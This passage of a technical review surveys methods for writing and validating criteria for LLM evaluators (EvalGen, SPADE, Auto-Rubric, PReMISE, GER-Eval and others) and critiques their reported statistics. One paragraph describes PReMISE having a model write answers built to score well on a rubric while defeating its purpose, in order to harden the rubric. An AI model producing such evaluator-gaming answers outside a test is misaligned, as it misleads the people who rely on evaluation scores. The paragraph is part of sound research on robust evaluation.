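Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes criteria without human editing and was built by some of the same people (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024). SPADE is based on the idea that developers reveal their criteria whenever they revise a prompt. For example, someone who adds a limit of 100 words has probably seen outputs that were too long. GPT-4 turns each revision into candidate checks. A handful of revisions often produces more than 50 checks, many of them redundant or wrong.

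SPADE then searches for the smallest set of checks that reaches a required coverage on labelled outputs without exceeding a maximum FFR. This is an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which each check is either in the set (1) or out of it (0). If there are few labelled outputs, they may include no example of some kind of failure, and the smallest set would then omit the check for it. SPADE's fuller version therefore adds a penalty for every omitted check that the chosen ones don't make redundant. On nine applications with about 75 labelled outputs each, this version used 14 per cent fewer checks and had a 21 per cent lower FFR than simpler baselines.

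The comparison of EvalGen with SPADE used GPT-3.5's outputs on two tasks. The model extracted six kinds of information from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, without revealing personal details, and wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and reviews. Two of the authors graded every output. SPADE received all of these grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task.

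| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Judging by the rates, both systems rejected 20 of the 51 good product descriptions, but EvalGen caught 36 of the 49 bad ones and SPADE caught 24. One of SPADE's checks searched for negative phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen's version used a model to judge whether the description was positive throughout. On the medical task, the systems differed only in the number of checks. SPADE's extra checks included a test for neutral tone, which the authors had not asked for in EvalGen.

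Neither system produced a reliable evaluator. Both missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs, and their alignment on that task was slightly lower than rejecting half the outputs at random would achieve. Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure. The published rates imply a kappa of about 0.27 for both systems on the medical task. For the product descriptions, they imply about 0.34 for EvalGen and 0.10 for SPADE. Shankar and colleagues wanted an FFR of at most 0.10 on both tasks, but SPADE found no workable set of checks for the product descriptions until they raised the limit to 0.40.

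EvalGen's advantage on the product task is large for a sample of this size, and it used far fewer grades. It is less clear that human editing caused the advantage, because the two systems also select checks differently, and the authors wrote EvalGen's criteria for a dataset that two of them had graded in full. A developer who had read only a few outputs might well have chosen worse criteria.

### Nine practitioners

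In the second part of the study, nine people who build LLM applications for companies or products used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. They started from a prompt that had GPT-3.5 pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched to a different task.

Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the suggested criteria. They usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. One said the suggestions cured their writer's block. The exception was a participant who received criteria that can't be tested by checking a single output, such as how quickly the model responds.

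Participants were much less satisfied with the finished checks. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the checks matched their grades had a median of 4 and ranged from 1 to 6. Part of the problem was the checks themselves. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers, but one wanted the model to ignore any company named in a hashtag, and another only wanted it to drop the # sign. GPT-4 wrote the same check for both, a search for the # character. This wasn't what the first participant meant, and more grades couldn't help because all the candidate checks had the same mistake.

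Shankar and colleagues give a different main reason for the low ratings. Participants were still unsure of their own criteria while they were grading.

### Criteria drift

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what their criteria are partly by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after reading more answers they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure what to do about names that came from hashtags.

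Adding an overlooked criterion is mostly an improvement, since the person would probably have accepted it from the start. Relaxing a criterion because the model often breaks it is more worrying. The standard then depends on the model being tested, and a worse model may be held to a lower one. Grades can also lag behind the person's opinion. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

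This matters for any method that treats human ratings as fixed. Suppose a developer grades 100 outputs, of which 20 include one entity that isn't a proper noun. The developer fails the first 15 of these, then relaxes the rule and passes the other five. If everything else is clear-cut, the strict rule matches 95 of the 100 grades and the relaxed rule matches 85. Searching for the best-matching criteria would therefore select the strict rule, which the developer has abandoned, and its high agreement would hide the error. Regrading the early outputs would fix this, but only if someone notices that the standard has changed.

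Shankar and colleagues name AutoCalibrate as a method that assumes a labelled set with settled criteria. Their objection to this assumption is strongest for a developer working alone on a new task. It is weaker for ratings that trained people produced under a written guideline, although even SummEval's experts agreed much more with each other after revisiting their scores.

The evidence for drift in this study is suggestive. Nine people volunteered in response to a Twitter post about validating evaluators, and nearly all worked on the same unfamiliar task with criteria that a model had drafted. Part of what looks like drift may be people learning the task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because criteria depend on the outputs, which change whenever the model does, but a 40-minute session is too short to test this.

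### Later evidence on drift

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) looked for drift in a more structured way in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users of such services wrote criteria for three prompts in their field, first from the prompt alone, then after reading three model-written answers. Five language models did the same.

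All three groups added or revised criteria after they saw the answers. The dietitians, for example, had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. One of them ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling because an answer had recommended them. The models' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained and never addressed anything missing or wrong. One model's criterion required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A model that revises criteria after reading outputs may therefore write the outputs' faults into its criteria.

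This affected people too. The criteria of all three groups converged on features that the answers happened to have, such as clear headings and an encouraging tone, and Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting. Their study design probably exaggerates how much the criteria changed. They told participants to refine their criteria or add new ones, and no group made a second attempt without seeing answers, so some of the new criteria might have appeared even if participants had not seen the answers.

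In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether people rate the same text consistently over time. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, with a median gap of 23 days. One idea appeared in both rounds, and the participants didn't know that it would. The intraclass correlation between their two overall scores for it was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their score exactly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance (95 per cent interval −0.12 to 1.01). The weight that participants gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not change significantly.

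The researchers often contradicted their own earlier ratings, but not clearly in one direction. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like noise than drift. The difference matters in practice because averaging several ratings reduces noise but doesn't correct for a standard that has changed. The study also couldn't detect new criteria, since everyone rated the same eight qualities in both rounds.

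Zhang and colleagues also fitted an LLM evaluator to the ratings from the first round and used it to pick the AI-generated ideas for the second. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but after subtracting each person's change in rating on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 (interval −0.77 to 0.45). The interval includes a gain of almost half a point, and the correction relies on one repeated idea per person, so their conclusion that tuning to a single round of ratings produces gains that don't last is too strong. Repeating a few texts is still an easy way to find out how much of an apparent improvement comes from changes in how people rate.

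### Criteria drawn from the texts

Criteria may drift more or less depending on where they come from. EvalGen suggests criteria based on the prompt, before anyone has studied the outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool that starts from the texts instead. GPT-4.1 compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of texts and gives reasons for each verdict, and Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria. It then assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. The user can edit the criteria and the scoring rules, or fix the score of a particular text.

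Chopra and colleagues tested Attune against GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts to improve their results, and gave both the same correctly scored examples, one per score level. Attune matched the human score exactly for 63 per cent of emergency patients' records, against 46 per cent for GEPA. The figures were 43 and 31 per cent for student essays, and 57 and 54 per cent for the relevance of products to a search.

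Before building Attune, the team watched 12 people use a simpler scoring tool, and these people also discovered their criteria gradually as they read. The eight specialists who tried Attune instead checked the criteria once, adding one or two or deleting up to three, and rarely went back to them. Criteria drawn from the texts may already have covered most of what people would otherwise have discovered while reading.

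But the specialists had only 35 to 40 minutes, and they kept changing the scoring in other ways. One told Attune to give more weight to persuasive reasoning in essays and less to the number of examples, which changed the standard without changing the list of criteria. Quick acceptance also doesn't show that the criteria were right. Chopra and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its verdicts, and that a tidy list of criteria can make scores look more objective than they are.

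### When people write first

A person can also write the criteria and have a model critique them. In *iRULER*, a system by Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), a model assesses the user's rubric against a second rubric of what good rubrics have in common, and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, this improved the rubrics more than ordinary written feedback from a model did. An LLM evaluator scored the rubrics' quality, and the team had checked its scores against human experts. However, a rubric that is better by general standards may not bring an evaluator closer to the user's own judgements, especially if those are still changing.

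All these arrangements need people's time, and experts have little of it. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts who helped write the evaluation criteria grew tired of repetitive tasks and found the criteria hard to design because they knew little about AI. Regrading old outputs after every change of criteria is the obvious remedy for drift, but it is the kind of repetitive work that tired these experts.

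## Auto-Rubric: a model infers criteria from human preferences

AutoCalibrate needs texts that people have scored. Human judgements of chatbots more often come as preference pairs, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers mainly use these pairs to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. A reward model's standards are encoded in its numerical weights, so people can't read or edit them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a language model infer the standards from the pairs and write them as criteria for an ordinary LLM evaluator. Later papers call the method Auto-Rubric. Like AutoCalibrate, it adjusts only the criteria.

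### From pairs to criteria

The method first handles each pair of answers separately. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reads the prompt, both answers and the human choice, and writes criteria that should explain the choice. It then compares the two answers using those criteria. If it picks the answer people preferred, the criteria go into a pool. If it doesn't, it reads a description of the error and revises the criteria, up to ten times.

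Suppose people preferred a short recipe to a long one that leaves out the oven temperature. The model might first draft a criterion that rewards detailed explanations, which would favour the wrong recipe. After that failure, it might revise the criterion to require every quantity, time and temperature that the cook needs.

The pool soon fills with near-duplicates. To thin it out, the method turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then looks for a set of criteria R, up to a maximum size, with the highest "coding rate":

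C(R) = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

E is a matrix with one embedding per column, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a constant that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The entries of EᵀE measure how similar the criteria are, and the determinant (det) is larger when the embeddings point in different directions, so the rule picks criteria that differ as much as possible. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method adds one criterion at a time, always the one that raises C most.

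If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises C to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already has two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either lowers C from 1.10 to 1.07, because dividing by |R| penalises larger sets.

The method works through the pairs in batches of ten and stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. A model then grouped these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clear structure, full coverage, and fidelity to tone and context. Each heading has four concrete checks.

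The formula for C doesn't include human judgements. Xie and colleagues say they want the set of criteria that reproduces the most preferences, but their method checks criteria only against the pair they came from. It therefore can't select a final set because that set scored well by chance on labelled data, as AutoCalibrate might. But it also doesn't remove criteria that fit their own pair and mislead on others.

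### Results on the benchmarks

Xie and colleagues tested the criteria on four reward-model benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), in which an evaluator must pick the better answer. Many of the questions concern maths, code or facts, so accuracy partly measures whether the evaluator can spot mistakes rather than whether it shares people's preferences. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Two of the baselines are prompts that people wrote for the chatbot benchmarks Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and a third is Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that condenses preferences into principles.

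| Evaluator's prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 81.8 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Five example preferences | 79.3 | 81.5 | 85.2 |
| Arena-Hard (human-written) | 82.3 | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| MT-Bench (human-written) | 82.0 | 80.6 | 84.7 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.5 | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| Auto-Rubric, from HelpSteer3 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 88.8 |

Evaluators scored 2.5 to 3.8 points higher with Auto-Rubric's criteria than with no criteria, and 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than with the better human-written prompt. The second comparison is only a rough test of model-generated against human-written criteria, because the prompts also differ in other ways. Auto-Rubric's lead over the older Inverse Constitutional AI is less consistent. With Qwen3-32B, nearly all of the lead comes from JudgeBench, and with Qwen3-14B, Inverse Constitutional AI scored one point higher.

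On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 75.6 without criteria and 82.3 with the full method. With parts of the method removed, it scored 79.8 when the model wrote criteria for each pair once and never revised them, and 79.1 when random selection replaced the coding rate. More than half of the gain therefore came from having some model-generated criteria in the prompt. Revising the criteria without checking them against the human choice lowered the score by only 0.3 points, to 82.0, but by 2.3 points on RM-Bench.

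### Are 70 pairs enough?

Seventy pairs are about 1.5 per cent of the data, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the rest largely repeats the same principles. Their main evidence is that the coding rate stopped rising, which means new criteria had begun to resemble the old ones. But more pairs might still have improved accuracy, and their ablations don't compare 70 pairs with several hundred.

Repeated runs give the claim better support. Xie and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times on different samples of HelpSteer3, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points, so small samples evidently give consistent results. But criteria inferred from UltraFeedback, where the preferences are GPT-4's, did nearly as well as those inferred from human preferences (84.4 against 84.6 on average with Qwen3-8B), so the criteria probably express general ideas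 about good answers and contain little that is specific to the raters.

The paper also contrasts its 70 pairs with the 26 million used to train Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that averaged 82.0. This comparison is misleading because Qwen3-8B already averaged 81.8 without criteria, and the 70 pairs added 2.8 points. On three of the four benchmarks, the evaluator also took a majority vote over five or ten answers, which takes more compute than a reward model's single pass. Another Skywork reward model averaged 90.9, higher than every evaluator that used Auto-Rubric's criteria.

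### Explaining a pair and predicting a new one

After revision, the criteria reproduced the human choice in 95.8 per cent of the HelpSteer3 pairs they came from, and GPT-4's choice in 99.2 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs. These figures are weak evidence of how the criteria would perform on new pairs, because the model was given the preferred choice when it wrote the criteria and could try again after each failure. An evaluator choosing at random would match the preferred choice at least once in ten attempts for 99.9 per cent of pairs.

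The criteria do much worse on new pairs. When Xie and colleagues applied the five headings separately to the test pairs, each heading was right in only 59 to 68 per cent of the cases where it favoured one answer over the other.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) independently tested several methods on four datasets, three with human preferences and the fourth UltraFeedback. Each method received 1,000 preference pairs from each dataset, except AgentEval, which sees only a description of the task. The paper then measured accuracy on up to 3,000 other pairs from the same dataset, averaging over three evaluators and two prompts.

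| Source of the criteria | Accuracy on new pairs (%) | Criteria that apply to a typical prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval (task description only) | 68.2 | 82 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.5 | 63 |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7 | 3 |
| PReMISE, before selection | 65.0 | 58 |
| PReMISE, after selection | 68.6 | 34 |

Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy, but it beat criteria written without any preferences by only half a point. Two other preference-based methods scored 68.1 and 68.2. On this evidence, the criteria a model writes from a thousand preferences are hardly more useful than those it writes from the task description.

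The last column makes Auto-Rubric's result harder to interpret. Its 20 criteria in this test were so specific that on average only 0.6 of them applied to an UltraFeedback prompt, so at least four prompts in ten had no relevant criterion. On those prompts the evaluator presumably relied on its own judgement. Criteria can also make an evaluator less accurate than it is without any, as PReMISE's selected criteria did with Qwen3-32B.

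### Scoring answers alone or comparing them

Auto-Rubric gives its evaluator both answers together, whereas many other rubric methods score each answer separately and choose the one with the higher total. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on BigCodeReward, in which people compared two programs written for the same request and voted for one or declared a tie. Its evaluator, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also received the programs' output or screenshots. A model wrote new criteria for each request.

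| Evaluator | Accuracy on 3,785 pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| No criteria, programs compared | 60.4 |
| Basic criteria, programs scored alone | 47.5 |
| Refined criteria, programs scored alone (best version) | 55.0 |
| Refined criteria, programs compared on each | 61.8 |
| Full CriterAlign | 66.3 |

When the evaluator answers yes or no for each program separately, a criterion that both satisfy gives no reason to prefer either, even if one satisfies it much better. The separate verdicts could also mislead. When a final call was given those verdicts and compared the programs, it reached at most 53.3 per cent, well below the plain evaluator.

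Comparing the programs on each criterion solved this problem but beat the plain evaluator by only 1.4 points. Most of CriterAlign's remaining gain came from human preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the fifth of the dataset set aside for training, including the human votes and the plain evaluator's verdicts and reasons, then summarised what people cared about and what the evaluator tended to miss or overrate. Adding this guidance to the plain evaluator, without any criteria, raised its accuracy from 60.4 to 64.4 per cent, about two thirds of the full method's gain. The guidance also raised the plain evaluator's accuracy from 65.0 to 67.7 per cent on WebDevJudge, a separate set of web-development comparisons.

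CriterAlign also discards any criterion-level verdict that changes when the two programs swap places. This removed 26 or 34 per cent of the verdicts, as the paper gives two inconsistent counts. Position bias was strong in this older, smaller evaluator, though it may have weakened in the newest ones.

### Accidental features of the preferred answers

If the preferred answers in a sample happen to have more headings, a model asked to explain the preferences may conclude that headings are good. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Open Rubric System* to Auto-Rubric and similar methods, whose criteria can reflect the tastes of particular annotators or models.

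Auto-Rubric's check can't detect the problem with a criterion that rewards headings, because that criterion reproduces the human choice whenever the preferred answer has more of them. The coding rate may make the problem worse, because it rewards criteria that differ from the others, and a criterion taken from one peculiar pair differs from all of them. The final grouping into broad categories probably removes many such oddities, and the published criteria include being concise and avoiding excessive formatting.

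Xie and colleagues have some evidence that their criteria don't simply reward length. They trained a small chatbot on the evaluator's preferences, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 54.2 to 57.0 per cent after a correction for style, while that of a chatbot trained with a Skywork reward model fell from 55.1 to 50.3 per cent. The results were weaker on RM-Bench's hard chat questions, where the worse answer has the advantage in length or formatting. Auto-Rubric's criteria greatly improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these questions, from 37 to 51 per cent, but that is still only about as good as random guessing.

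Roy and colleagues deal with one form of the problem by testing each criterion on many pairs of answers. PReMISE first collects the qualities on which paired answers most often differ. Length is one such quality, but the longer answer may be preferred only half the time, in which case a criterion about length doesn't help predict which answer is preferred. They therefore keep a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs. This filter raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent.

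Such a filter removes criteria that fit only a few pairs by chance. It can't remove a bias that most annotators share, since a criterion that rewards long answers would pass if people usually chose them. An evaluator needs that criterion if it is meant to predict people's choices, but may be better without it if it is meant to measure quality.

A second repair in PReMISE rewrites criteria that are easy to exploit. One model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another checks whether they do. Rewriting the criteria reduced the rate of successful deceptions from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. Accuracy on human preferences stayed at about 65 per cent, so criteria can become harder to exploit without improving the evaluator's agreement with people.

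Jia and colleagues use human preferences less directly. A model writes new criteria for each pair from the differences between the two answers, without access to people's choice. Human preferences influence only the guidelines for writing criteria. The model that revises the general guideline receives the guideline's overall accuracy but not the pairs. Guidelines for particular domains depend more closely on preferences, because they come from comparing the evaluator's verdicts with human choices on sample pairs, with experts approving the edits. Accuracy on Chinese user preferences was 74.6 per cent with the original guideline, 80.9 with the revised general one, and 82.3 with a domain guideline added. Auto-Rubric reached 78.0 in their tests, but it scored answers separately. Their own system reached 76.2 that way, so the comparison doesn't show that their criteria are better.

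Even when the human choice is hidden, a model can still build criteria around whatever it sees. In one of CriterAlign's examples, a user wants a C++ program that displays Rule 30, a simple pattern-generating procedure. Only the second program prints in colour, and one of the generated criteria asks whether the program uses colour codes effectively. The evaluator counted this in the second program's favour and chose it, and Li and colleagues present the case as a success. But the first program, as printed in the paper, implements a different procedure, Rule 56, which is a much more basic fault. One of the five criteria they list asks whether the program applies Rule 30 consistently across all cells. The second program won on that too, but Li and colleagues attribute this to how it handles the edges of the grid and don't mention that the first program uses the wrong rule.

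Comparing more answers while writing criteria may improve accuracy. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) kept the better answer on RM-Bench concise and made the worse one longer or added formatting. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell less when the method had also compared alternative answers while writing its criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) builds one bank of criteria for all prompts, refines it on pairs of answers that are hard to separate, then prunes it.

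### What 26 cases can establish

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used very few labelled cases to choose between rubrics in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. Their evaluator reads the record of an AI agent's work and decides whether the agent succeeded. The labels come from the task environment rather than from human raters. In tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

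Quinn and colleagues started with a generic rubric in the style of G-Eval and had a model repeatedly revise it using cases the evaluator had misjudged. They kept the version that did best on 26 validation cases. With that version, the evaluator judged 20 of the 26 correctly, compared with 17 with the generic rubric.

A lead of three cases is very weak evidence. Even if the new rubric corrected three errors and introduced none, an exact test would give p = 0.25. Getting below 0.05 would take six corrections and no new errors, which would require about 52 cases at the same rate. The new rubric was also the best of five revisions, so some of its lead was probably luck. Only four of the 26 agents had succeeded, so an evaluator that always answered "fail" would have scored 22 out of 26.

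The results on 62 held-out cases were similar. The new rubric was right on 48 and the generic one on 45 (p = 0.248), while always answering "fail" would have been right on 52. Each rubric correctly identified only two of the ten successes. Cohen's kappa, which gives no credit for always answering "fail", was 0.09 for the new rubric and 0.03 for the generic one.

Quinn and colleagues put more weight on false passes, since approving a broken agent is worse than rejecting a good one. The new rubric passed 6 of the 52 failed agents and the generic one passed 9. That is a reduction of one third, though they describe it as about half as often, and it rests on the same three cases as the difference in accuracy. They also tested the method on WebShop, a shopping simulation with graded outcomes. There the new rubric ranked the outcomes slightly better (Spearman 0.41 against 0.37), but its scores had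 a larger average error (0.34 against 0.29). The difference in error was the only statistically significant difference they reported between the two rubrics.

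## GER-Eval: models write and apply criteria of their own

A model can also write criteria without learning from human judgements, as AgentEval did in the PReMISE tests. In February 2026, Siro and colleagues studied such criteria with GER-Eval (Generating Evaluation Rubrics for Evaluation), a framework in which a model writes criteria for a task and then scores texts with them. They wanted to test a common assumption in earlier work that evaluators become more reliable when they use their own criteria.

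GER-Eval concludes that models apply their own criteria consistently, but agree much less with one another and match human ratings less well. Each claim needs a different measurement, and the paper's tables support some claims much better than others.

### How the experiment worked

The study used five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B. All five date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The texts came from SummEval, USR, HelpSteer2 and SumPubMed (summaries of biomedical papers), with 50 items from each.

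Every model wrote criteria under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only a task description based on the dataset's paper. The second added three sample inputs, such as news articles or dialogue histories. In the third, each sample input came with one good and one bad output, which Siro and colleagues chose using human ratings. Human ratings influenced the criteria only in this third condition, where the model saw six rated outputs. Unlike in AutoCalibrate, nobody then selected the criteria that best reproduced the ratings.

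For each criterion, the model wrote a name, a description and a scale, and then a short scoring instruction. For chatbot replies, for example, GPT-4o proposed creativity, scored from 1 to 5, and later gave one reply a 4 for its novel narrative elements. The models scored the texts with their own criteria and, separately, with the human-written ones. They used each set of criteria both with and without sample outputs and scores in the prompt.

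### How many criteria match a human one

The models wrote five to eight criteria per dataset. Siro and colleagues merged near-duplicates and used GPT-4o to judge whether each remaining criterion substantially covered one of the human criteria. The table gives the average percentage that did across the five models, with the lowest and highest percentages in brackets.

| Dataset | Task description only | With sample inputs |
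|---|---|---|
| USR | 91 (75–100) | 82 (60–100) |
| HelpSteer2 | 87 (67–100) | 88 (67–100) |
| SumPubMed | 73 (33–100) | 62 (33–75) |
| SummEval | 61 (40–80) | 49 (20–75) |

The paper's text puts the share above 80 per cent on most datasets, but the averages exceed 80 on only two of the four. It also names SumPubMed as the dataset with the lowest share, but SummEval's share is lower in both columns.

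Each percentage is based on only a few criteria. On SummEval, GPT-4o's 80 per cent is four criteria out of five, and GPT-4o-mini's 40 per cent is two out of five. The other three models also had two matches each, out of three or four criteria. One more or one fewer match would change any of these figures by 20 points or more. The paper breaks HelpSteer2's human rubric into 11 items, while SummEval has four qualities, so a generated criterion for HelpSteer2 has more chances to match.

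The statistic also doesn't measure how many of the human criteria the model left out, so a model that wrote only "fluency" for SummEval would score 100 per cent.

Rated outputs did not bring the models' criteria closer to the human ones overall. Averaged over all models and datasets, 78 per cent of the criteria matched human ones with the task description alone, 70 per cent with sample inputs, and 77 per cent with outputs rated good and bad. Compared with sample inputs alone, rated outputs raised the share for Llama, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini but lowered it for GPT-4o and Qwen. The closed models did not write more human-like criteria than the open ones, although the paper's conclusion suggests they did. Mixtral had the highest share with the task description alone (92 per cent), and Llama had the highest with rated outputs (94 per cent).

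Much of the overlap comes from a few general terms. Seven names account for 224 of the 356 criteria the five models wrote: relevance, coherence, accuracy, engagement, clarity, conciseness and completeness. "Relevance" alone appears 55 times in 60 sets of criteria. People who write guidelines use the same words, so a model could match many human criteria even with little information about a particular dataset.

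The result also depends on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and expert criteria for 105 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was around 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

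### A model's agreement with itself

Siro and colleagues measured self-consistency by comparing the scores a model gave with and without sample outputs in the prompt. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Own criteria | Human criteria | Models more consistent with human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.68 | 0.93 | 5 of 5 |
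| HelpSteer2 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 2 of 5, with 2 ties |
| SumPubMed | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2 of 5 |
| SummEval | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0 of 5 |

These figures do not support the paper's claim that models apply their own criteria more consistently than human ones. On USR, every model was more consistent with the human criteria, and for four of the five the difference was large. Llama's correlation was 0.58 with its own criteria and 0.93 with the human ones. On average, the models were clearly more consistent with their own criteria only on SummEval, and much of that difference comes from Mixtral. Even there, four of the five models repeated their exact score slightly more often with the human criteria.

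The USR result doesn't prove the opposite claim either. Most of USR's human criteria allow only two or three scores, which are easier to repeat than scores on a five-point scale like the one GPT-4o gave the creativity criterion. Mixing scales can also inflate a correlation, as the human ratings show below. A fair test would use the same scale for both kinds of criteria.

High exact agreement can also be misleading. When GPT-4o applied its own criteria to SumPubMed, exact agreement was 92 per cent, the highest in the study. But the correlation was only 0.53, probably because GPT-4o gave nearly all the summaries the same score.

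This comparison is also an imperfect measure of consistency, because a model may change its scores after learning something from the scored sample outputs. On HelpSteer2, adding the samples raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.07 to 0.12 for four of the five models. If those four had ignored the samples, they would have appeared more consistent but been less accurate.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use changes that should make no difference: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They then fit a model from educational testing, which assumes that every text has a hidden quality θ. The probability that a text gets a score of at least k is

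P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α measures how sharply the evaluator separates texts above the threshold from those below it. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but the text's quality, θ, stays the same because rewording the prompt doesn't change the text. Choi and colleagues can therefore separate the effect of the wording from real differences in quality. They compare an evaluator with people only if it passes this check.

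They do it in that order because validity, meaning that the scores measure what they are supposed to measure, requires consistency but isn't guaranteed by it. An evaluator that scored every text by its length would be perfectly consistent but not a valid judge of quality. An inconsistent evaluator cannot match people closely. On SumPubMed with the human criteria, two sets of GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.24. If they differed only by random error, the model's expected correlation with even perfect human ratings is at most √0.24, or 0.49. Its actual correlation was −0.09 without samples and 0.06 with them. Mixtral's scores on the same summaries were much more consistent, at 0.76, but their correlation with the human ratings was still only about 0.3.

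### Criteria that one model writes and others apply

To test whether criteria transfer between models, Siro and colleagues had all the models score texts from USR and SumPubMed with GPT-4o's criteria and with Llama's. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the models give identical scores. The paper's appendix reports the same statistic for human-written criteria. The table shows the average over the criteria in each set, and the human-written rows cover scoring with and without sample outputs.

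| Who wrote the criteria | USR (dialogue) | SumPubMed (biomedical summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| People, without sample outputs | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| People, with sample outputs | 0.67 | 0.08 |

On dialogue, the models agreed well on Llama's criteria (0.73 to 0.81), somewhat better than on the human ones. Agreement on GPT-4o's criteria varied more, from 0.78 for depth to 0.49 for humour and 0.40 for creativity, perhaps because judging humour and creativity is subjective for models too. The paper's text gives a range of about 0.7 to 0.8 for both sets, but only the values for Llama's criteria fit that range.

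On biomedical summaries, agreement was close to zero and human-written criteria barely improved it, so model-written criteria can't explain the low figures. Siro and colleagues attribute them to the specialised knowledge that such summaries demand. That may be right, but general criteria such as clarity and coherence did no better than accuracy or terminology. The models may have been unable to judge these summaries, or the 50 summaries may have been too similar in quality for any evaluator to rank reliably.

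So the evidence for what the paper calls separate "evaluation dialects" is weak. A later survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), nevertheless states the conclusion more strongly, citing GER-Eval as showing that generated rubrics "fragment significantly across models". That would make it a mistake to write criteria with one model and use them with others, but the USR results contradict this as a general rule.

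High agreement between models would not show that they are right, because they might all be wrong in the same way. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests transfer more usefully, by measuring accuracy against human preferences between images. It kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the evaluator and changed only the model that wrote the criteria.

| Who wrote the criteria | Agreement with human preferences (%) |
|---|---|
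| No criteria | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2 |

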